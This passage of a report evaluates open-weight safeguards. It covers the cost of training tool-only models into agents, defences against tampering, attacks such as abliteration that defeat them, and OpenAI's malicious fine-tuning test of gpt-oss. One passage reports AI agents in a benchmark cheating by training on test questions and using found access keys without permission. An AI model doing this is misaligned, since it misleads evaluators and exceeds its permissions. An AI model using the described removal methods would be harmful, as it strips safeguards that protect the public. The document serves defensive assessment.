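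They estimate that beating earlier fully open coding agents costs $2,000, or 40 accelerator-days, including the recordings and the training. Matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight model that scored 50.0%, would cost about $9,000. The $2,000 estimate works out to about $2 per accelerator-hour, and at the $10 assumed in earlier sections it would be $9,600. Removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 45 minutes on one chip, so this work needed over a thousand times as much accelerator time for a model less than half the size. It costs considerably more than removing refusals, but a determined individual could still afford it.

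Such fine-tuning would also be hard to notice. Aguirre proposes that developers report any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed in the first section, 40 accelerator-days of fine-tuning would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or one seven-thousandth of that threshold.

Much of the saving came from skipping a step that earlier researchers had thought necessary. Those researchers had used only projects with good automatic tests, so that software could confirm each recorded repair. Shen and colleagues replaced the tests with a rough comparison between two versions of the same change. In experiments with up to 7,400 examples, they found that recordings which failed even this comparison were just as useful for training. Their explanation is that an unsuccessful run can still show a model how to turn an intention into an edit. The need to check every example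 is therefore less of an obstacle to restoring a restricted model's abilities than one might expect.

The choice of examples still matters a lot. Fine-tuning on an earlier dataset, SWE-smith, left Qwen 3-32B at 25.6%, barely above its previous score, but raised the older Qwen 2.5-32B to 32.6%. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on one public dataset and sees no improvement, the dataset may be a poor fit for that model.

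Someone modifying a model for a narrow purpose can spend less. Shen and colleagues trained a version on 8,000 runs from a single project, Django, for about $1,300. It solved 52.2% of the Django problems, slightly more than the 51.2% solved by the model it had learned from. Training on even 16,000 general programming examples did not produce the same result.

The method depends on having a skilled agent to copy. Shen and colleagues used two open-weight models from Z.AI as teachers, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, which scored 50.5% and 60.8% on the main test. They write that a student seldom does much better than its teacher. So if a developer released a tool-only model far more capable than any available agent, training it on recordings of those agents might leave much of its potential unused. The experiments with password-locked models gave a similar result when the demonstrations came from a weaker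 model. This protection would weaken whenever any developer released a better agent.

The recordings also need to be made only once. Shen and colleagues published more than 200,000 of them with their code, so others can train a coding agent without paying to make their own.

### Seventy-eight examples

Xiao and colleagues used far fewer recordings. They were encouraged by LIMO, an earlier study in which 817 selected examples raised a model's performance in mathematics by 45.8 percentage points. For their own experiment, they chose 78 requests involving software development or research, and four doctoral students worked through each one with GPT-5 until they succeeded. Fine-tuning on the recordings raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model in the same family, rose from 17.0% to 34.3%.

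The runs averaged 42,400 tokens, so the whole set was about 3.3 million tokens. Even if each token used all 355 billion of GLM-4.5's parameters, one pass through the data would take about five hours on the accelerator assumed earlier. But the weights fill 710 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the job would need many chips at once. The human labour probably cost more than the computation.

Three larger collections gave worse results on AgencyBench. Training on 10,000 coding examples raised the score only to 47.8%, while training on 7,610 examples of web tasks lowered it to 36.7%, and on 260 examples from another collection to 29.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agentic skill comes from careful selection of training examples rather than large amounts of data.

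That conclusion goes further than the results support. The 78 examples covered the same two kinds of work as AgencyBench, and the students recorded them with the same command-line toolkit that the researchers used in testing. The paper's sample request is to build the board game Gomoku in several stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is also to build Gomoku. Even if that request wasn't in the training set, the examples were evidently close to the test. With only ten tasks, a large improvement on two or three can also change the total a lot.

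Performance elsewhere improved much less. The paper reports a rise from 43.0% to 57.2% across its "generalization" tests, but that average includes AgencyBench. The average for the other seven rises from 42.1% to 45.6%. The largest gain among them was 8.8 points, on a test of tool use in a shop setting, while scores on scientific programming barely changed. Without the toolkit, the fine-tuned model scored only about one point higher than the original. It seems to have learned to work better with one set of tools on one kind of project, which could be enough for someone who wants that kind of work done.

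### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can in principle make a model better than any existing agent, because the model doesn't need a skilled agent to copy. The training requires tasks that a computer can mark and a safe, separate environment for every attempt.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained in this way, without any recordings, from the same Qwen model that Shen and colleagues used. The agent solved 42.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems at the first attempt, compared with 24.4% for the untrained model in Shen and colleagues' table. Its score rose to 59% with extra computing during the test. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the page that accompanies the published weights, says the training took 200 steps. A single step can draw on a large number of attempts, so 200 steps can amount to a lot of training.

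By the first section's estimate, 320,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, by a model with 8 billion parameters, would take about 14 hours on one accelerator. The same number of attempts at 32,000 tokens each, by a model with 32 billion parameters, would take 128 times as long, or about 75 days. That excludes the time the accelerator spends waiting while software runs tests. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matched SkyRL, another coding agent trained with reinforcement learning, at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

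Reinforcement learning also requires skill, which adds to the expense. Shen and colleagues describe it as unstable and sensitive to small choices in the set-up. They note that recent papers on training coding agents this way average 12 or more authors, while their own team had five people.

Reinforcement learning also works poorly when the model rarely succeeds, as happened with some of the password-locked models. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, a version of Qwen 3-8B trained by reinforcement learning scored 9.4%, while their own version, trained on recordings, scored 31.7%. Different teams trained the two models, so the method may not explain the whole difference. A modifier could combine the methods by training the model on recordings until it sometimes succeeds, then switching to reinforcement learning.

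This combination would matter most for a model more capable than any agent available to copy, because the recordings would only have to get it started. The second stage would still require computing power, environments and expertise, which for now probably limits this route to professional teams and well-resourced groups.

### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

Lack of skill may soon be less of an obstacle. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures whether an AI agent working alone can turn a base model into a useful one. The agent gets a small base model, a test to improve its score on, and ten hours on a single high-end chip. It has to find or create the training data, choose a method, run the training and check the results. At the $10 an hour assumed earlier, the chip time would cost $100, plus the cost of running the agent.

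The best agent in the original study brought its models to an average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents with one of the base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion parameters.

| Who did the post-training | Function calling | Short programming problems | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
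| Nobody (base model) | 0.0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 56.1% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 34.5% | 19.9% |
| The model's own developer | 84.0% | 70.1% | 44.8% |

*Scores of Qwen3-4B-Base after post-training by different AI agents, from* TrainExplorer. *The average is weighted.*

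GPT-5.6 Sol closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. The two studies' averages aren't directly comparable, since the newer one comes from a single base model, but agents have probably become better at this work.

Function calling, the ability to write correct tool calls, is the closest of these tests to the restriction discussed here. The base model scored zero. After at most ten hours of training directed by an AI agent, it scored higher than the developer's own version. In the original study, GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved a similar result with a small Google model, which reached 89%. A developer therefore could not rely for long on poor tool calling to keep a model from acting.

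The results were erratic, though. Two of the five newer agents left the base model's function-calling score at zero. One was Kimi K3, the only open-weight model of the five and therefore the only one people could use to convert restricted models without a host being able to stop them. But Kimi K3 improved the base model's programming more than any other agent in the table, so its zero may be due more to a formatting mistake than to a general inability to do the work.

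Some agents in the original study cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that someone else had already fine-tuned, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Training on the test questions makes a score meaningless. Downloading a fine-tuned model breaks the benchmark's rules, but it would help someone trying to restore a missing skill in practice, if a different model with that skill were good enough for their purpose.

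Researchers are already trying to improve on these results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that give the agent a more organised way to search for data, plan its training runs and record what worked. It also contributes a large supply of practice tasks, meant to train models to do post-training well with less outside structure. All this evidence comes from small models with clear numerical targets, and an agent might struggle to convert a model with a thousand times as many parameters across many machines.

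### How much the starting models already knew

These experiments could make agentic skill look easier to create than it is, because fine-tuning may mostly have elicited what the models had already learned. The amounts of data support this reading. At the one bit per token assumed earlier, Xiao and colleagues' 78 runs could supply at most about 3.3 million bits, or roughly 400 kilobytes. That is enough to teach a style of working and some useful habits, but hardly enough to teach the knowledge needed to build a chat system or analyse scientific data.

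The same applies to the small Qwen model. In ten hours, the accelerator assumed earlier could train a model with 4 billion parameters on about 600 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than the trillions in a modern pretraining run. The model is very unlikely to have learned to program in that time. Its initial score of 6.1% on programming problems probably reflects a base model's tendency to continue text instead of giving an answer that the test can mark. The zero for function calling may have the same cause.

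Shen and colleagues chose Qwen 3-32B partly because it was already good at tool calling. GLM-4.5 was even better, with a reported tool-calling success rate of 90.6% before Xiao and colleagues trained it. Neither experiment tried to teach tool use to a model that had never seen a tool call.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. DeepSWE solved 71.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 42.2% on the first attempt. If the Qwen model also solved about 71% in 16 attempts before this training, the training would mainly have made occasional successes more frequent. If it solved far fewer, the training probably gave the model abilities that it had lacked or had shown too rarely to be useful. The two models' single-attempt scores are compatible with either explanation.

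The distinction matters little in practice for an ordinary open-weight model. Such a model was trained on large amounts of code and documentation, so the inexpensive methods are likely to work on it whichever explanation is right. The distinction does matter for a proposed model that would be built without agentic skill, because adding that skill might cost more.

To be useful, however, a tool-only model has to do more than recite facts about code. To explain how to repair a program, it needs to understand the code, predict what a command will do and suggest the next step if the first one fails. An agent uses much the same skills and then acts on the answer. A developer could remove tool calls and recorded runs from the training data without much effect on the model's explanations but, as with Moonshot's cyber data, could hardly remove the general skills that both kinds of model depend on.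 The most useful tool-only models are therefore probably the easiest to convert into agents.

### From short tests to long tasks

The opposite error is to treat a higher benchmark score as proof of a capable autonomous agent. Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is then

pⁿ

If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99%, it finishes 82% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the task has 200 steps. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this simple calculation underestimates how often they succeed. It still shows why an agent that handles short tasks well may fail at long ones, and why a small gain in reliability per step can greatly improve its chance of finishing.

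Shen and colleagues' results hint at this problem. They trained their model only on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, and it almost equalled Devstral-Small-2 when both worked within that limit. When they doubled the limit, their model improved to 54.2%, but Devstral-Small-2, whose developer had trained it on longer texts, reached 59.1%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, Devstral-Small-2 reached 68.0%. Training on longer runs would probably narrow the gap, but it would require more memory and computing.

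SWE-bench Verified also makes an agent's work easier in some ways. The problems come from popular public projects, so the models had probably read much of the code during pretraining. Each task has a clear description and a definite end, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. Harmful uses of an autonomous agent might involve unfamiliar systems, vague goals and opponents who respond. The gains from cheap fine-tuning are therefore strong evidence that people can convert a model into a working agent, but weaker evidence of how much that agent could do without supervision.

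### An experiment on a model built without agentic skill

Researchers could directly test whether a tool-only restriction can last by building a model with that restriction and trying to train it to use tools. They would train two language models from scratch on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out tool calls, recorded runs of agents and command-line sessions. A third model's text could also leave out computer code, to test whether a wider gap lasts longer. Researchers would then train all three in the same way to answer questions as assistants, with no practice in using tools.

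The researchers would first run each model in several scaffolds, with many attempts at each task, to check that the filtered models lacked the skill. They would then fine-tune all three models on recorded runs and with reinforcement learning, starting with a few dozen examples and continuing well past the 40 accelerator-days that Shen and colleagues needed. The tests should include long tasks of a kind not used in the fine-tuning, because otherwise a model could do well by learning one type of task. The most informative result would be the ratio of the training that filtered and unfiltered models need to reach the same score.

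A model with 8 billion parameters would be large enough to start with, because Shen and colleagues' model of that size solved 31.7% of the software problems. Training each model on 550 billion tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 760 accelerator-days by the formula from the first section, or $183,000 at $10 per accelerator-hour. A model trained on so few tokens might be too weak for long tasks, and the experiment would then need simpler tasks or a larger budget.

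If the filtered model matched the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, training on ordinary text would evidently be enough to prepare a model to act, and leaving agentic material out of the training data would protect little better than leaving out the scaffold. If it needed a hundred times as much training as the unfiltered model, the restriction would be a serious obstacle for individuals and small teams. The researchers would also have to measure how well the filtered models answer ordinary questions about planning and programming, since a restriction that lasts only because the model is a poor assistant would be little use to a developer.

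## Judging training meant to withstand modification

Developers can train a model so that its restrictions are harder to remove, and researchers have published several methods that they say do this. The methods that other researchers have tested mostly failed once the testers changed the attack. An assessor should therefore treat such training as extra work for the modifier, find out how much work it adds, and assume that someone will do that work if the forbidden capability is valuable enough.

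### Why resistance is a matter of cost

Ideally, a protected model would work normally and allow harmless fine-tuning, but make harmful fine-tuning slow, expensive or damaging to the model. It is hard to allow one kind of fine-tuning while hindering the other, because both change the same weights with the same algorithm.

An absolute guarantee against modification is implausible. Whoever holds the weights can choose the data and the method, train for as long as they can afford, and restart from a fresh copy after every failure. They could even overwrite the weights completely and train a new model. Casper and colleagues therefore write that a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

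*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) excludes attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could build their own unrestricted model. It also notes that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it strongly resistant to tampering but useless. A claim of tamper resistance therefore needs measurements of both how much training the restriction survived and how much ordinary ability the model lost.

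Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams tested defences, the best resisted only several hundred updates. One update may use 64 examples, so the two figures are closer than they look, but both are small. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 500 updates of the size assumed in the section on unlearning would take about 33 minutes on one accelerator and cost less than $6 at $10 an hour.

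### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. Then the developer repeatedly simulates an attack: fine-tune the current model on harmful material for 64 updates, measure how well that worked, and adjust the weights from before the attack so that it would work less well next time. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

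λ₁ × (attacker's success after fine-tuning θ) + λ₂ × (damage to θ's ordinary behaviour)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each goal. Working out exactly how a small change in θ would affect the result of 64 later updates may not be feasible, so the method treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured the attacker's success. When they maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply during the first few updates, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text worked better, and the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

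An unprotected Llama 3 8B model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. The same attacks raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU from 31.2% to an average of 64.9%. However, TAR also reduced accuracy on other academic subjects by 10.6 points, averaged over the three fields that the researchers protected.

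TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the model with ordinary refusal training. Its score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Noise and self-destruction

In representation noising, the developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave later fine-tuning with little useful structure to build on. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the method held against every attack the researchers tried at lower learning rates, where each update moves the weights less. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at a higher rate defeated it.

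The result also depends on random choices made during training, which researchers fix with a number called a seed. With one seed, the protected model withstood three passes through the harmful data, while with another it failed in a single pass at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) repeated one attack with three seeds and got harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for representation noising. A rival defence, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5. A researcher who used only the first seed would have ranked representation noising ahead of BECON, although its average over the three seeds was worse.

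It is harder to tell how much representation noising reduces ordinary performance. A model with this defence scored 6.2 on the same conversation test when Tamirisa and colleagues evaluated it, but it was a version of the older Llama 2 7B, so the score doesn't isolate the defence's effect.

SEAM, which Yuhui Wang and others introduced in 2025, tries to make harmful training destroy the model. For any task, the gradient describes how the model's error changes as each weight changes, so it determines which way an update will move the weights. SEAM trains the model to minimise

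cos(gradient for harmful answers, gradient for harmless answers)

This quantity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. At −1, an update that improves the model's harmful answers makes its harmless ones worse. Someone who keeps training for harm should therefore end up with a model that is bad at everything. Likewise, harmless fine-tuning should make the model worse at harmful tasks. But the gradients depend on the current weights, so they may not stay opposed after an attacker has moved the weights some distance.

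SEAM seems to make a model moderately less useful. When Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the model's score on MMLU, the general exam used in earlier sections, fell from 68.0% to 63.0%. The model wrongly refused 2.6% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1%. Their version of TAR reduced the MMLU score much further, to 47.4%. However, they trained it to protect refusals and simulated shorter attacks than Tamirisa and colleagues had, so TAR may be able to do better.

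### Limits on how fast the weights can learn

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on representation noising, has since co-written *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of a class of defences that try to increase the number of updates an attacker needs. That number depends on curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the error changes as the weights change. High curvature forces the attacker to take small steps, because large ones overshoot and make the error grow rapidly.

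SpecDef, a defence against fine-tuning, raises the curvature of the training loss without changing the model's answers. For example, a model might have only two weights and multiply its input by one and then the other. If both weights equal 1, adding 0.001 to the second changes the output by 0.1%. If the weights are instead 1,000 and 0.001, the model starts with the same output, but adding 0.001 to the second weight doubles it. SpecDef similarly enlarges part of each selected weight matrix and adds a layer that cancels the effect. The attacker then has to take steps so small that the computer's limited numerical precision prevents useful progress.

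At a strong enough setting, the defence made fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B break down within about ten updates at every learning rate tested, and it changed the model's scores on general tests by no more than one point. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a developer who used it would give up one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

It is also easy to undo for someone who understands it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the enlarged matrices with the layers that cancel them. More importantly, they prove that hiding the change better would not solve the problem. If the defence enlarges a layer by a factor M, an attacker can spread that enlargement over k layers, each of which needs a factor of only

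M^(1/k)

For example, a millionfold enlargement can be split into three enlargements of a hundredfold each. The attacker's model grows in proportion to the number of layers that share the enlargement, while the enlargement in each layer shrinks much faster. In an experiment with one protected layer, undoing a millionfold enlargement took two extra layers, and undoing a billionfold enlargement took three. When the researchers protected every layer of a small model at their strongest setting, the attack raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

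The proof covers defences that slow learning by changing the weight matrices. Under the paper's assumptions, no other way of rewriting a model can raise the curvature without limit. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend these defences for preventing accidents, such as the unintended loss of refusals, and not for stopping a determined adversary. Even preventing accidents would require a version that allows harmless training.

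### False answers after an attack

*Fool's Gold*, described in the section on refusals, is a defence that makes a model give false answers once someone has removed its refusals. Russinovich simulates abliteration during training and trains the model to give false answers only in that altered state. Separate training goals keep the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

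He checked the mechanism by training a model to produce a harmless marker phrase instead of false answers. When he trained it under simulated attack, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of the model's responses before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards. A developer can evidently tie a behaviour quite precisely to the removal of refusals.

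The seven models that met his criteria also stayed within his preset limits on changes in ordinary behaviour. The protection weakens when an attacker asks repeatedly. By combining the most common elements of 64 answers, he reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests to one model, and the method recovered considerably more from some other models. An attacker able to check each element could have assembled a correct procedure for 41.7% of the requests to the same model.

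The defence is also limited to first releases, because an attacker who can download the unprotected original has no reason to use the protected version. It does not stop people from fine-tuning the model on correct hazardous information. Although the false answers are meant to be useless, Russinovich does not guarantee that they are safe, and says that safe deployment would need closer supervision of their content.

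### What happened when researchers changed the attack

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others, examined defences of this kind in several case studies and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. Kuo and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple variations in fine-tuning can defeat such defences. Casper and colleagues cite it for the point that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

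Rosati and colleagues' experiments show that a defence can appear to succeed or fail depending on the attacker's learning rate. They fine-tuned protected models at five learning rates, aiming for a score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. At the lowest rate, a model protected by TAR had reached only 30.7% after 510 updates, which looks like a successful defence. At the other four rates it passed 60% after 66 to 126 updates. An unprotected model needed 10 to 30 updates at those rates, so TAR slowed the attack by a factor of roughly three to seven. A model protected by representation noising passed 60% after 30 to 40 updates. Rosati and colleagues have their own defence to promote, but they also helped develop representation noising, so they were reporting the failure of their own earlier work.

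Even the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* passed 60% after about 126 updates at the fastest rate, although it had withstood 10,000 updates in the original study. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, but the 10,000 figure probably also depends on the choice of attack.

An attacker may be able to overcome a defence just by fine-tuning for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues.

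Kuo and colleagues used two attacks from the section on refusals that require no fine-tuning: abliteration and supplying the first words of a compliant answer. They report that success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across several model sizes and families. The table shows the effect of abliteration on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Protection | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
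| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

*Share of harmful requests in three public tests that drew a harmful answer, before and after abliteration, from Kuo and colleagues.*

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three tests. TAR did better, but the headline range doesn't quite describe its results, because the TAR-trained model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack. Supplying the opening words of the model's reply was usually a much weaker attack than abliteration and often succeeded less than 16% of the time.

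The success rates for abliteration are on the high side because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. Ten variants, chosen in advance using separate requests, still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

TAR's exact resistance is uncertain. In a second table in the same paper, its HarmBench result after the full search is 77% instead of 33%. On BeaverTails, a later experiment with a different judging model gave 83% instead of 26%. TAR's large loss of general ability could also explain some of its apparent resistance, since a less capable model may write fewer answers that a judge considers harmful. The results for SEAM are consistent enough to support a firmer conclusion.

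These attacks worked because the defences left most of the harmful knowledge in the weights and protected only the refusal. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a conference version of their paper, Kuo and colleagues conclude that current defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment. But they tested models trained to refuse, so their results don't directly apply to TAR's more successful use in hiding knowledge about biology. The tests with different learning rates are more relevant to that use.

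### Why one successful defence doesn't generalise

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR unusually thoroughly, with 26 attacks that varied the data, the learning rate and the method of fine-tuning. They made clear that all 26 were fine-tuning attacks and that they excluded attacks that rely on prompts. These results do not show that TAR resists tampering in general.

An average over many attacks can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose that 20 of 26 attacks left a model at 28% and the other six raised it to 60%. The average would be 35.4%, almost exactly TAR's figure, yet anyone who found one of the six would recover most of the capability. TAR's actual results may not follow this pattern, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that it was less reliable against some learning rates and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. An assessor should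 ask for the worst result as well as the average.

The same mistake can happen with any new defence. A developer trains the model until a chosen list of attacks fails, and an attacker then looks for one that isn't on the list. Casper and colleagues name several methods that researchers have not yet tested adversarially against tamper-resistant models, including merging a model with another and removing some of its weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

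### Layered defences and higher costs

Proponents can reply that an imperfect defence still helps. Tamirisa and colleagues consider TAR's weaknesses fixable and report that a developer can patch a gap by training against the attack that exposed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. A defence that turns a five-minute job into a week of expert work would deter some of the less skilled or less motivated users.

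Kuo and colleagues provide some evidence for combining defences. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies the principle of TAR to a different attack. It simulates abliteration during training and makes the altered model worse at producing harmful text. They tested ART both alone and in combination with the other defences.

| Protection | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
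| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

*Share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B, from Kuo and colleagues.*

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR alone did much less than ART against abliteration. Combining them kept most of the benefits of each, so the proponents are right that layers can complement one another. But models with the best combination still gave harmful answers to 43% of requests after one attack and 67% after the other. Each layer was also tested against the kind of attack it was designed for, so these results provide little evidence of how well the pair would resist a third kind.

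In a model with about a billion parameters, ART used alone raised wrongful refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%. The researchers did not report these rates for the larger model in the table.

A publisher can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so any defence also has to withstand attacks that researchers invent after the release, for as long as the model remains useful.

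The argument from cost also depends on how much the cost rises. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Making an attack take seven times as long matters little if it originally took a minute, and an attacker who pays for it can share the modified model. It would be more useful to report the cost of the cheapest successful attack that independent testers found, including failed attempts, data and labour, alongside the same figure for the unprotected model.

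## Testing a restriction before the weights are released

To find out whether a restriction will withstand fine-tuning, a developer has to try to remove it before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, using training methods that few attackers could match, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. Few other developers have published a test of this kind. Most report only how the unmodified model behaves, which is a poor guide to how it will behave after someone retrains it.

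### The test, step by step

An assessor can work through six steps in order.

1. Name the forbidden capability, choose tests that measure it, and decide what score would count as failure. The assessor should write this down before seeing any results, because it is tempting to move the line afterwards.
2. Fix the budget and skill of the person who might restore the capability. An individual with $500 and public software calls for a different test from a professional team with $1 million.
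3. Choose several kinds of modification and tune each one properly. A model that refuses needs abliteration as well as LoRA and full fine-tuning. An unlearned model also needs retraining on harmless text about the same field. A filtered model needs training on the missing subject and a trial with documents in the prompt, and a tool-only model needs a scaffold and recordings of a skilled agent.
4. Measure compliance (whether the model tries to answer) separately from competence (whether its answer is any good).
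5. Put an unrestricted version of the model through the same modifications. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the restriction or to the model's general weakness. Often only the developer has such a version, so an outsider must use the most similar model available.
6. Report the cheapest modification that broke the restriction, including the cost of failed attempts. If nothing broke it, report the largest budget tried. The true cost of breaking it is higher than that, by an unknown amount.

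Compliance is hard to measure. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, describes a trial of 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of harmful requests, but in another 15% of cases they warned about the danger and then supplied the content. Compliance was 17% when the testers openly stated a harmful aim and 42% when they said the request was for research, although the technical content was the same.

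### What 10,000 updates cost

Researchers often state the size of an attack in updates, which can make a small budget sound large. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 updates, for example, using about 300 million tokens. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the formula from the first section gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Fine-tuning would take about 8.6 hours on the assumed accelerator. That would cost $86 at $10 an hour, or $17 at roughly $2 an hour, the rate implied by Shen and colleagues' estimate for training coding agents. The actual runs took about 34 accelerator-hours, four times as long, so a realistic range is $70 to $340. The experiment therefore shows that the restriction withstands fine-tuning by someone who has the right text and a few hundred dollars for computing.

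The number of updates is also ambiguous, because an update can cover any amount of text. Here each one covered about 30,000 tokens. If each had covered a single example of 500 tokens, 10,000 updates would have used one sixtieth as much text. A test report should therefore also give the number of tokens and accelerator-hours.

A budget can also be too large to be informative. At $10 an hour, $1 million buys 100,000 accelerator-hours, enough to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens about six times. Someone with that much money doesn't need to break the restriction on a model of this size. The budget in step two should therefore stay well below the cost of building an equivalent unrestricted model.

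### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models it released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker, a technical expert who can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role and fine-tuned the model with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

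The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while working through specialist problems, including finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Browsing had greatly improved earlier models' results in this field. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the researchers' approximate expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols, despite training on that task.

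The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the two models performed about equally on average.

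The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often only by a little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols. It was clearly ahead of all three other open-weight models only on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it beat the DeepSeek model by roughly 3 to 5 points. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, both released after SecureBio's assessment, were competitive with the fine-tuned model.

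The researchers did not fine-tune these rivals, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with other models in their ordinary form. This probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. An overestimate is the more cautious error when deciding whether to release a model, but the size of the real gap remains unknown.

### Why the cyber training achieved little

For cybersecurity, the researchers gave the model a terminal, standard testing tools and a web browser. They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. To prevent cheating, they blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks that require a sequence of steps for the final test.

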